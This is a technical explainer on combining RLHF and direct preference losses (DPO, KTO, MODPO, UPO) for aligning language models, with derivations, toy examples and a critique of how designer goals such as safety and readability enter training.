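# Combining reinforcement learning and direct preference losses when aligning language models: methods, trade-offs and limits

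## Two ways to train a language model on preference judgements

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Two families of methods dominate this stage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a second model that scores answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the judgements. Since 2024, researchers have proposed methods that combine elements of both in one objective. The combination is attractive because DPO takes little compute and is fairly steady to train, while RLHF can train a model towards any goal that someone can turn into a score.

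Before preference training starts, pretraining has taught the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, and supervised fine-tuning has trained it on prompts paired with good answers. Preference training then adds comparisons between answers, because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) adds that there is rarely a single correct response when the goal is a quality such as politeness or harmlessness.

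In one example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, so it is the chosen response and the first is the rejected one. The annotator may have preferred it for the correct name, the note of caution or the extra detail, but the label records only the preference, so we can't tell which from this pair alone.

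### The objective that both routes share

The mathematics treats a language model as a policy: a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The model as it stands before preference training is the reference policy, π_ref. Suppose for the moment that every response has a known score r(x, y), its reward. The standard objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

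The first term is the average reward of the responses the policy generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses, and it is zero when the two distributions coincide. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence.

The penalty is there mainly because the reward is, in practice, an estimate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many developers who train models to reason on problems with checkable answers switch the penalty off entirely. Most of the combined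 methods, though, start from the penalised objective.

That objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy, π\*, is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to one. It is optimal because the objective for each prompt can be rewritten as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

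For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, β is 1, and the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B and C. The multipliers are e ≈ 2.718 for A and 1 for B and C. Dividing each multiplier by their sum gives the new policy, with probabilities of 0.576 for A and 0.212 each for B and C.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
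|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Always A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.099 | −0.099 |
| Exact solution | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.123 | 0.453 |

Always answering A earns the most reward but scores worst overall, because at this β the divergence penalty is larger than the reward gained. The solution depends on β. At 0.1 it puts more than 99.9% of the probability on A, and at 10 it stays close to the reference policy and gives A a probability of about 0.356.

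### Reinforcement learning in two stages

Nobody observes rewards. What developers have is a pile of comparisons, and to get from one to the other they need an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response to another a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

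In the toy case, annotators would prefer A to B in σ(1) = 73.1% of comparisons and would split evenly between B and C. These predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so rewards of (6, 5, 5) predict the same choices as (1, 0, 0), and the two cannot be distinguished with any amount of pairwise data. They also lead to the same optimal policy, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and denominator of the solution by the same factor.

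The first stage of RLHF fits a reward model. Developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. They do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the chosen response and y_l is the rejected one.

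The second stage trains the policy on the penalised objective, with the fitted reward model supplying r. The exact solution is no direct help here, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and for real text that sum is hopelessly long. So the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards those that did well. Two algorithms recur in the literature on combined methods:

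- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates each token's advantage, meaning how much better things turned out than expected at that point, with the help of an extra learned network, and clips each update so that no step changes the policy too much.
- Leave-one-out REINFORCE draws several responses to the same prompt and uses each response's reward minus the average reward of the others as its advantage.

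If the second algorithm drew A, B and C once each at the start of training, their advantages would be 1, −½ and −½, so A's probability would rise and the others' would fall. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, proposed this simpler algorithm for language models because PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the extra network. They argue that PPO's safeguards suit policies that, unlike pretrained language models, start from random settings. Leave-one-out REINFORCE beat both PPO and DPO on every dataset and model they tried.

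### Direct preference optimisation

DPO comes from reading the exact solution backwards. Instead of starting with a reward and working out the best policy, start with a policy and ask for which reward it would be the best one. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward: β times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probability of the response. Anyone who has both models can compute it. The second term contains the intractable sum, but it depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the two models and the labelled pairs:

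$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big]$$

Here r̂_w and r̂_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Each equals β log(π/π_ref), where π is the policy being trained, and the average is over the labelled pairs.

In the toy example, the policy (0.576, 0.212, 0.212) gives A an implicit reward of log(0.576/0.333) = 0.547, and B and C −0.453 each. These are all below the true rewards by log Z = 0.453, but the difference between A and B is still exactly 1, and the loss depends only on that difference.

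Training on each pair raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Each update has a weight that increases with the rejected response's implicit reward relative to the chosen one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the model's output could degenerate. The weight also determines where training stops. If annotators prefer A to B in 73.1% of comparisons, the policy stops changing once A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1. At that point, each pair that favours A has a weight of 0.269 and each pair that favours B has a weight of 0.731, but there are enough more pairs favouring A that their effects cancel.

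*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that the two methods reach the same policy only under certain conditions. Neither method wins in every experiment. Rafailov and colleagues had models of six billion parameters summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a head-to-head comparison on Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Tuning and data differ between such studies, so a gap of a few points in win rate is weak evidence about the methods themselves. DPO's practical advantage is clearer, because it needs neither a separate reward model nor text generation during training.

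### Learning from single labels

Both routes so far need pairs of responses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only individual responses marked good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO takes the implicit reward of a response and subtracts a reference point, β times the current KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. It then passes the result through the logistic function, with the sign flipped for bad responses, and trains the policy to make the output large. If the model makes a good response more likely through a change that shifts its behaviour everywhere, the reference point also rises and cancels the gain. Developers can weight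 good and bad responses separately to compensate for having more of one than the other. KTO matched or beat DPO on models of one to 30 billion parameters, and for one seven-billion-parameter model it still did so after 90% of the good examples were removed. Much of the data came from splitting ordinary preference pairs, but KTO also outperformed DPO when only one response per prompt was kept. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues nonetheless conclude that no single loss is best everywhere.

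### Fixed and freshly generated responses

Offline training uses a fixed set of responses collected before training begins. On-policy training uses responses that the model generates during training. (Some papers call this "online", and some also use "on-policy" for responses from the model as it was just before preference training.) PPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE are usually on-policy, and DPO and KTO are usually offline, but this is not the defining difference between the two routes.

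Developers can choose the loss separately from whether to train on fixed or freshly generated responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a variant of PPO on fixed data, with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one, and it did as well as DPO on all their models except the largest. Developers can also apply the DPO loss to new pairs that the current policy generates and a person or a reward model labels. So when a study finds that "RLHF beats DPO", the cause may be the loss, the explicit reward model or the fresh responses, and a comparison that changes all three at once cannot separate their effects.

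### What users prefer and what a designer wants

The reward behind the comparisons, called the preference reward, reflects the taste of whoever made them. It is unknown and has to be inferred. The company that builds the model usually has goals of its own, such as low toxicity, a reading level suited to schoolchildren or avoiding a particular harm. For many of these goals, a program can compute a score for any piece of text, and this score is called an auxiliary reward.

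Annotators' preferences can conflict with what a model's designer wants. In *Unified Preference Optimization*, Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) describe asking versions of Llama-13B for the worst profane words. The version trained with DPO replied with profanity, while the one trained with KTO advised against using such words. The response that annotators had chosen in the dataset was a rant about human stupidity, which neither answers the user nor suits a cautious company. Even when there is no conflict, preference pairs may not capture something the designer cares about. In the toy case, B and C have the same preference reward, so the trained policy gives each a probability of 0.212, even if one is much easier to read.

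An auxiliary reward is easy to add to RLHF. The second stage needs only a number for each response, so a designer can add a toxicity score, for example, to the reward model's output and train on the sum. Any program can produce the score, because the algorithm multiplies by it and never differentiates it. DPO's derivation eliminates the explicit reward and leaves only the pairs and their labels as inputs, so there is nowhere to add such a score. Much of the work on combined methods aims to make the designer's score usable again without the overhead of the full reinforcement learning stage.

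### Three meanings of "unifying"

Several papers claim to unify RLHF and DPO, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Some papers treat reinforcement learning and direct preference losses as special cases of one general formula. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a framework from NVIDIA, trains the policy so that its implicit rewards for several responses match the scores of an explicit reward model. One way of measuring the mismatch gives DPO, and another, applied to newly generated responses, gives leave-one-out REINFORCE. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes even pretraining in the same form as RLHF and DPO. In this form, every method adjusts the log-probability of each token, and methods differ in where the text comes from, how large a coefficient scales the adjustment and what keeps training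 stable. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) sorts methods by their preference model, their way of staying near the reference policy and their source of data. Such schemes don't by themselves give the model a new goal, but they help researchers compare methods fairly by changing one component while holding the others fixed.

Unified Preference Optimization (UPO), a method by Badrinath and colleagues, adds a reward term for the designer's goals to a direct preference loss for the users' judgements. A weight between the two terms sets how much each one counts.

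Other work mixes fixed and freshly generated responses in one training run. One reason, given in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024), is that collecting new labels during training is expensive, while large fixed datasets are often cheap and narrow down where to search. HyPO, a similarly named method from *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), computes the DPO loss on fixed pairs but estimates a KL penalty on responses that the policy has just generated, which need no labels. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) draws its pairs with equal probability from a fixed dataset and from the supervised fine-tuned model's responses, then applies the ordinary DPO loss to both.

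A method can unify the two routes in one of these ways and not in another. UPO combines reward and preference in its loss, but its data are purely offline because it takes all its responses from a fixed dataset. HyPO mixes offline and online data, but apart from the KL penalty it trains only on users' preferences, so a designer has no way to add a goal such as simpler or cleaner language.

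## Deciding which goals preference pairs can carry

Before choosing a loss, a designer has to decide which goals to leave to the preference data and which to score separately. The request for the worst profane words shows why this choice is hard, because the most helpful answer is unsafe. One label on one pair can't settle the questions Badrinath and colleagues raise: whether the model should comply at all, how a designer could set an acceptable level of toxicity, and what to do when the chosen response is as poor as the rant in that example.

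Meta treated helpfulness and safety as distinct goals when it collected preference labels for *Llama 2* (2023), its family of openly available models. Its example was detailed instructions for making a bomb, which an annotator could call helpful even though they broke the company's safety guidelines. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so anyone who trains on them inherits whatever trade-off the annotators made between goals.

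### How often the labels and the designer's goals conflict

Badrinath and colleagues trained on a mixture of three public datasets and had two designer goals, safe content and simple language. They measured safety with a classifier that estimates the probability of toxicity, obscenity, identity attacks, insults, threats and sexually explicit material, and simplicity by computing each text's school grade level. The classifier rated fewer than 5% of the responses unsafe. The chosen response was less safe than the rejected one in 22.2% of pairs and less readable in 54.1%.

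The 22.2% figure overstates the conflict because it counts any difference in the classifier's score above 0.001. If fewer than 5% of responses are unsafe, at most about 10% of pairs can contain an unsafe response, so the classifier rated both responses safe in more than half of these conflicts. The bigger problem for safety in this data is probably that few pairs provide useful information about it.

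By contrast, the labels carry almost no information about readability. They favor the harder-to-read response in 54.1% of pairs, which is only slightly more than half. Even so, the models trained with DPO wrote at an average grade level of 8.7, up from 7.6 before preference training. The labels may not be the only cause, since DPO also made some of these models ramble, but training on preferences alone did not keep the language simple.

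Other datasets contain sharper conflicts. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared annotators' quality labels on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries with a second label that always favours the shorter summary. The two labels disagreed in 60% of pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) varied the share of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons used to train a reward model. When all the training data came from one goal, the model did far worse than chance on comparisons about the other. Uneven mixtures reduced accuracy less in larger models.

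The direction of the conflict also depends on who labelled the pairs. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that finds recurring differences between the two responses in a pair and estimates how much each one changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant. On LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, refusing the user's request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A developer who mixes these two datasets trains the model on opposite preferences about refusals.

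Movva and colleagues distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, no number of labels will show whether people want formality. When the responses do differ in some trait, the label may reflect something other than the annotator's opinion of that trait. In one dataset, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. Most of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A model trained on these labels could still learn to avoid the subject where it is relevant.

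Before relying on preference pairs to teach a goal, a designer can therefore check whether the responses within pairs differ on it often enough and whether annotators mostly chose as the designer would have. Helpfulness will usually pass both checks. In the data that Badrinath and colleagues used, safety is weak on the first check and readability on the second. On LMArena, refusing toxic requests fails the second check by a wide margin.

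### The argument that pairs are not enough

Badrinath and colleagues go further and argue that binary preferences are the wrong vehicle for a designer's goals even in principle. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When goals conflict, the designer needs control over how all the possible responses to a prompt rank against each other.
2. Pairs can determine such a ranking exactly only in very large numbers, on the order of |A| log |A| for each prompt, where |A| is the number of possible responses. A reward function can represent any ranking (for example, by giving the k-th best response a reward of 1/k) and needs only one score per response.
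3. Methods that add scores to a DPO-style loss still need a winner and a loser in each pair, and with several conflicting goals it may be unclear which response is which.
4. When the scores strongly contradict the label, these methods stop learning.

They conclude that the designer's goals should enter training as scores on individual responses, which is how UPO handles them.

The bound on the number of pairs comes from the theory of sorting. There are n! possible rankings of n responses (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k rankings. Sorting n responses therefore takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about n log₂ n − 1.44n for large n. For 1,000 responses, that is at least 8,530 comparisons, while scoring each response once takes 1,000 scores.

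That is correct, but it has little bearing on language models. The two counts differ only by a logarithmic factor, and both are too large to be practical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so nobody could score or sort them all.

The theorem also assumes a learner that cannot generalise. Such a learner treats every response as unrelated to the others, so learning that A is better than B tells it nothing about a paraphrase of A. Language models and reward models do generalise, and all preference training depends on this. UPO depends on it because its dataset contains only a handful of scored responses for any prompt.

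Training also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, which an exact ranking does not give. If three responses have equal reference probabilities and β = 1, rewards of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 give the best response a probability of 0.47, while rewards of 10, 5 and 0 give it 0.99, although the ranking is the same. Under the Bradley-Terry model, repeated comparisons carry information about these gaps, because a 73% majority implies a gap of 1. The sorting argument omits this information because it considers only comparisons that always come out the same way.

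Finally, when a program can score responses against a goal, those scores also supply the preference pairs. Scoring 1,000 responses to one prompt yields 499,500 comparisons. So the theorem doesn't show that pairs can't carry a designer's goal. The argument's stronger claim is about what happens when a score and a human label disagree.

### Adding the designer's score as a margin

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced multi-objective DPO (MODPO), the main method that the criticism targets. Suppose the designer wants to maximise the sum of the preference reward r_p and an auxiliary reward R. The exact solution of the penalised objective then satisfies

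$$r_p(x,y)+R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Move R to the right-hand side and subtract the equation for the rejected response from the one for the chosen response. The Z(x) terms cancel, as they do in DPO, which leaves

$$r_p(x,y_w)-r_p(x,y_l)=(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)-m,\qquad m=R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)$$

The labels depend only on the preference reward, so this difference goes into the Bradley-Terry model:

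$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-m)\big]$$

This is the DPO loss with its margin shifted by m. If the chosen response is also better by 2 on the designer's score, the policy has to favour it by 2 more than the users' preference alone would require. In the full version, the goals have weights that sum to one, and the loss divides both β and the weighted auxiliary difference by the weight on preferences.

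The derivative of log σ(z) is σ(−z), so the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(m-(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big)\Big]$$

The pair's weight, σ(…), is always positive, so each pair pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, even when the designer's score strongly favours the rejected one.

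Suppose annotators chose A over B, but B is better by 5 on the auxiliary reward, so m = −5. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero. The pair's weight is then σ(−5) = 0.007, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. The pair has almost no effect, and the small effect it has pushes the policy toward A, the response with the lower auxiliary reward. Badrinath and colleagues describe this degeneration.

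But the calculation covers only one label. If the preference gap between A and B is 1, as in the earlier toy case, 73.1% of the labels favour A and 26.9% favour B. The labels that favour B have a margin of +5 and a starting weight of σ(5) = 0.993. The table shows how the gap between the implicit rewards of A and B changes when both kinds of label are present.

| Label | Share of labels | Weight at the start (gap 0) | Weight at a gap of −4 |
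|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred, which raises the gap | 0.731 | 0.007 | 0.269 |
| B preferred, which lowers the gap | 0.269 | 0.993 | 0.731 |
| Net push (share × weight) | | −0.262 | 0 |

The net push has the right sign from the beginning and is slightly stronger than the 0.231 that ordinary DPO would start with on the same labels. It reaches zero at a gap of −4, the correct total of 1 from the users' preference and −5 from the designer's score. In general, the net push equals p − σ(gap − m), where p is the share of labels that favour A. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) derive the same identity for ordinary DPO, where m is zero, in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*. Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that adding the margin does not restrict which reward functions the loss can represent.

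So the failure depends on each pair having a single label. With only "A preferred" in the data, the loss keeps falling as the gap rises, and no finite score from the designer can reverse that. In ordinary DPO, too, the loss on a pair with one label always falls as the gap grows. *Suan* (2026) describes Identity Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, as a remedy for gaps that grow without limit. It uses a squared loss that pulls the gap towards a fixed target. If that loss had a target of 1 and were shifted by the same margin of −5, the gap would settle at −4 even with one label, but the target would be the same for every pair, however strong the preference.

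Most pairs in real datasets have only one label, but a model learns from many similar pairs at once, and opposite labels on those can stand in for the missing ones. In an experiment that supports this, Zhou and colleagues replaced the human labels in a question-answering dataset with random ones and used scores for relevance, factuality and completeness as the margin. Random labels make p one half, so the correct gap is exactly m, and only the scores should influence what the model learns. MODPO still trained well enough to beat reinforcement learning on the same three goals. Its training accuracy also rose much as DPO's did, although an average over the whole dataset could hide a stall on a small number of severe conflicts.

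The margin also has to be large before learning stalls. In the experiments by Badrinath and colleagues, the auxiliary reward lies between 0 and 1. With equal weights on the two goals, the worst possible margin is −1 and the starting gradient weight is 0.269, about half of DPO's. A margin of −5 requires the largest possible difference in auxiliary reward and a weight on the auxiliary goal five times the weight on preferences. The problem is therefore rarer, but it arises when the designer cares most about the auxiliary goal.

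The criticism is strongest when preference labels systematically conflict with the designer's goal. If LMArena users nearly always vote against a refusal, similar pairs won't have the opposite label, and the fitted Bradley-Terry model will have a huge preference gap that the designer's score must outweigh. Badrinath and colleagues suspect that contrary labels and the scarcity of unsafe responses explain MODPO's weak safety results in their tests, but they did not vary either one separately.

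Chen and colleagues object instead that MODPO needs separate reward models for different weightings. But in the original method, developers train the auxiliary reward model once and reuse it, though they must train a new policy for each weighting.

### Relabelling the pairs

A designer can also change the labels instead of the loss. In the example, the combined score favours B by 4, so B becomes the chosen response and ordinary DPO then trains the model to prefer it, as intended. *BSO* (2026) describes several methods of this kind. One relabels each pair using reward minus a weighted harm score, and another builds artificial pairs using reward plus a weighted safety score. SafeDPO needs only a safe-or-unsafe mark on each response, and swaps the labels when the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. It can also add a margin on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, but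 this margin is a heuristic, whereas MODPO's follows from its objective. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses a similar "safe-first" rule as a baseline, in which the helpfulness label decides when both responses are harmless and the harmlessness label decides when only one is.

Relabelling can work with few changes. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs that most clearly contrasted a refusal with an unsafe answer, swapped up to 1,000 labels, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of a standard benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), with no clear loss on the other parts. Because they tested reward models, the result shows that the labels improved but is only indirect evidence that a policy trained on them would be safer.

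A combined score, however, requires a number for the users' preference as well as for the designer's goal, which usually means training the reward model that DPO was meant to avoid. Rules like SafeDPO's avoid this by giving safety absolute priority, so a slightly unsafe but excellent answer loses to a safe but useless one. Relabelling also discards the size of the difference, since combined gaps of −4 and −0.1 both become "B preferred". A developer could retain the size by drawing labels at random with probabilities set by the gap, so that A wins σ(−4) = 1.8% of the time when the gap is −4, but this also needs the combined score.

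Merging goals into one label also hides the trade-off between them from later users of the data. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, scores responses on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but a popular version reduces these scores to one chosen and one rejected response. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 pairs from UltraFeedback. Two general-purpose reward models matched the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs, while a scorer trained for safety matched only 45.2%. Anyone who trains on the merged labels adopts their balance between goals, and has to go back to the original scores to change it.

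Chen and colleagues keep a separate label and a separate DPO loss for each goal instead of merging them. This needs no reward model, but it also loses information about how much the two responses differ. If two goals with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 disagree about a pair, the weighted sum of their losses is minimized at an implicit reward gap of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, however much the responses differ. Their method adjusts the combined gradient to look for updates that improve both goals. When the goals disagree about a pair, no update based on that pair alone can improve both, because its two gradients point in opposite directions. Any joint improvement must therefore come from interactions between pairs.

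Vu and colleagues found that dropping the conflicting pairs hurts performance. Their method chooses which pairs to label, and for which goal, by estimating how much each label would change the policy. Between 29% and 80% of the pairs it chose were conflicting, depending on the dataset and the stage of training. When they excluded those pairs and used the same labelling budget on others, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, though often only slightly. Their explanation is that the policy can come to agree with every label on a pair without conflict, after which further training on that pair changes the policy little. Reward models supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the experiment is weaker evidence about human preferences.

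None of these remedies helps when both responses in a pair are poor. In the profanity example, swapping the labels would remove the rant from the chosen side but would not produce a good answer. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) instead has the model generate new responses intended to be better on both goals, and trains on those. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, the new responses scored significantly higher on both goals. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, they were more harmless but scored 0.4 lower on helpfulness.

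## Adding a reward term to a preference loss

UPO adds a term to an ordinary preference loss, such as DPO or KTO. This term makes every response in the dataset more likely, by an amount that depends on the response's auxiliary reward. Badrinath and colleagues, who published the method in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, derive the term from the reinforcement learning objective, using several approximations that affect what the method can do.

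### From a joint objective to a weighted likelihood

The starting point is the usual penalised objective with the designer's goal added:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_p(x,y)+\alpha A(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad A(x,y)=R(x,y)-V(x)$$

Here r_p is the preference reward, R is the auxiliary reward and α sets the weight of the auxiliary goal. The advantage A is R minus V(x), the reward expected for prompt x. Subtracting V(x) doesn't change the best policy because V(x) depends only on the prompt.

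The exact solution has the same form as before, but now it factors:

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\underbrace{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(\alpha A(x,y)/\beta\big)}_{\propto\;\pi_r^*(y|x)}\;\exp\!\big(r_p(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The policy π_r\* would be best if the designer's goal were the only goal. The joint solution is therefore the policy that ideal preference training would produce with π_r\* as its reference policy.

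The three responses from earlier have equal reference probabilities and preference rewards of 1, 0 and 0, with β = 1. If C is much easier to read than the others, so that αR is 2 for C and 0 for A and B, then π_r\* is (0.107, 0.107, 0.787). Multiplying A's probability by e and rescaling gives the joint optimum, (0.245, 0.090, 0.665).

One way to use the factored solution is to run DPO with π_r\* as the reference policy. This leads straight to MODPO's loss, with a margin of α times the difference in auxiliary reward. Badrinath and colleagues derive that loss in their appendix, but the printed version has a reversed sign. The probability that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ should be

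$$P(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi^*(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}-\alpha\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\big)\Big)$$

The appendix swaps y₁ and y₂ on the right-hand side of the formula, so the formula gives the probability of the opposite choice. For A and B in the example, it would give 26.9% instead of the correct 73.1%. A loss built on it with y₁ as the chosen response would train the model towards the rejected one. The error probably did no harm, because UPO's algorithm never uses this formula and the MODPO gradient in the main text has the right sign.

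Badrinath and colleagues consider MODPO's loss insufficient in practice. They keep the ordinary preference loss, which they write L_Ψ and maximise, and add a separate term that pulls the policy towards π_r\*. The term is a forward KL divergence, which averages over the target's responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r^*\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y\pi_r^*(y|x)\log\pi_r^*(y|x)-\sum_y\pi_r^*(y|x)\log\pi(y|x)$$

Only the last sum depends on the policy being trained. Substituting the formula for π_r\*, dropping its normalising total and averaging over the dataset in place of the reference policy gives

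$$\max_{\pi}\;L_\Psi(\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\exp\!\big(\alpha A(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\log\pi(y|x)\Big]$$

The added term is an advantage-weighted likelihood. It is the supervised fine-tuning objective with each response weighted in proportion to the exponential of its advantage. The term follows AWAC, a 2020 algorithm by Nair and colleagues for reinforcement learning from recorded data.

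The reverse divergence, KL(π‖π_r\*), averages over the policy's own responses, so a developer would have to either generate responses during training or reuse stored ones, weighting each by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under whatever produced it. These ratios multiply across tokens, so if the policy makes each token just 1% more likely, the ratio for a 1,000-token response is about 21,000. Badrinath and colleagues blame this for the instability of some earlier offline methods, which have to clip the ratios. UPO's weights depend only on the reward, so they can't grow in this way.

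The forward version also has drawbacks. The responses in a preference dataset come from people and other models, so the target is the dataset's mixture of responses reweighted by the advantage, which may be far from anything the reference policy would generate. The normalising total also differs between prompts, so dropping it gives more influence to prompts whose responses vary widely in auxiliary reward, though the effect is small when all the weights are close to one.

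### The value head and the training loop

To estimate V(x), Badrinath and colleagues add a value head, a small three-layer network on top of the language model. They train it by expectile regression, a form of least squares that can treat overestimates and underestimates differently:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big],\qquad u=R(x,y)-V(x)$$

At τ = 0.5, V is the average reward. Higher values of τ move V towards the best rewards seen for similar prompts. If a prompt's responses score 1 and 0 equally often, V settles at 0.5 when τ is 0.5 and at 0.9 when τ is 0.9. Badrinath and colleagues assume τ = 0.5 in one calculation but don't state which value they used in training. The choice probably matters little, because a change in V multiplies the weights of all the responses to a prompt by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them stays at exp(α(R₁ − R₂)/β).

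In the main experiments KTO supplies the preference loss. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy and the reference policy compute the log-probability of every response in the batch, which gives the KTO loss.
2. The value head predicts V for each prompt, and subtracting this from the auxiliary reward gives the advantage.
3. The code multiplies the advantage by a temperature of 0.5 and takes the exponential. The result is the weight on the response's log-probability, which the code also divides by the number of tokens.
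4. The total loss is the KTO loss, plus 0.5 times the weighted likelihood loss, plus 0.1 times the value loss.

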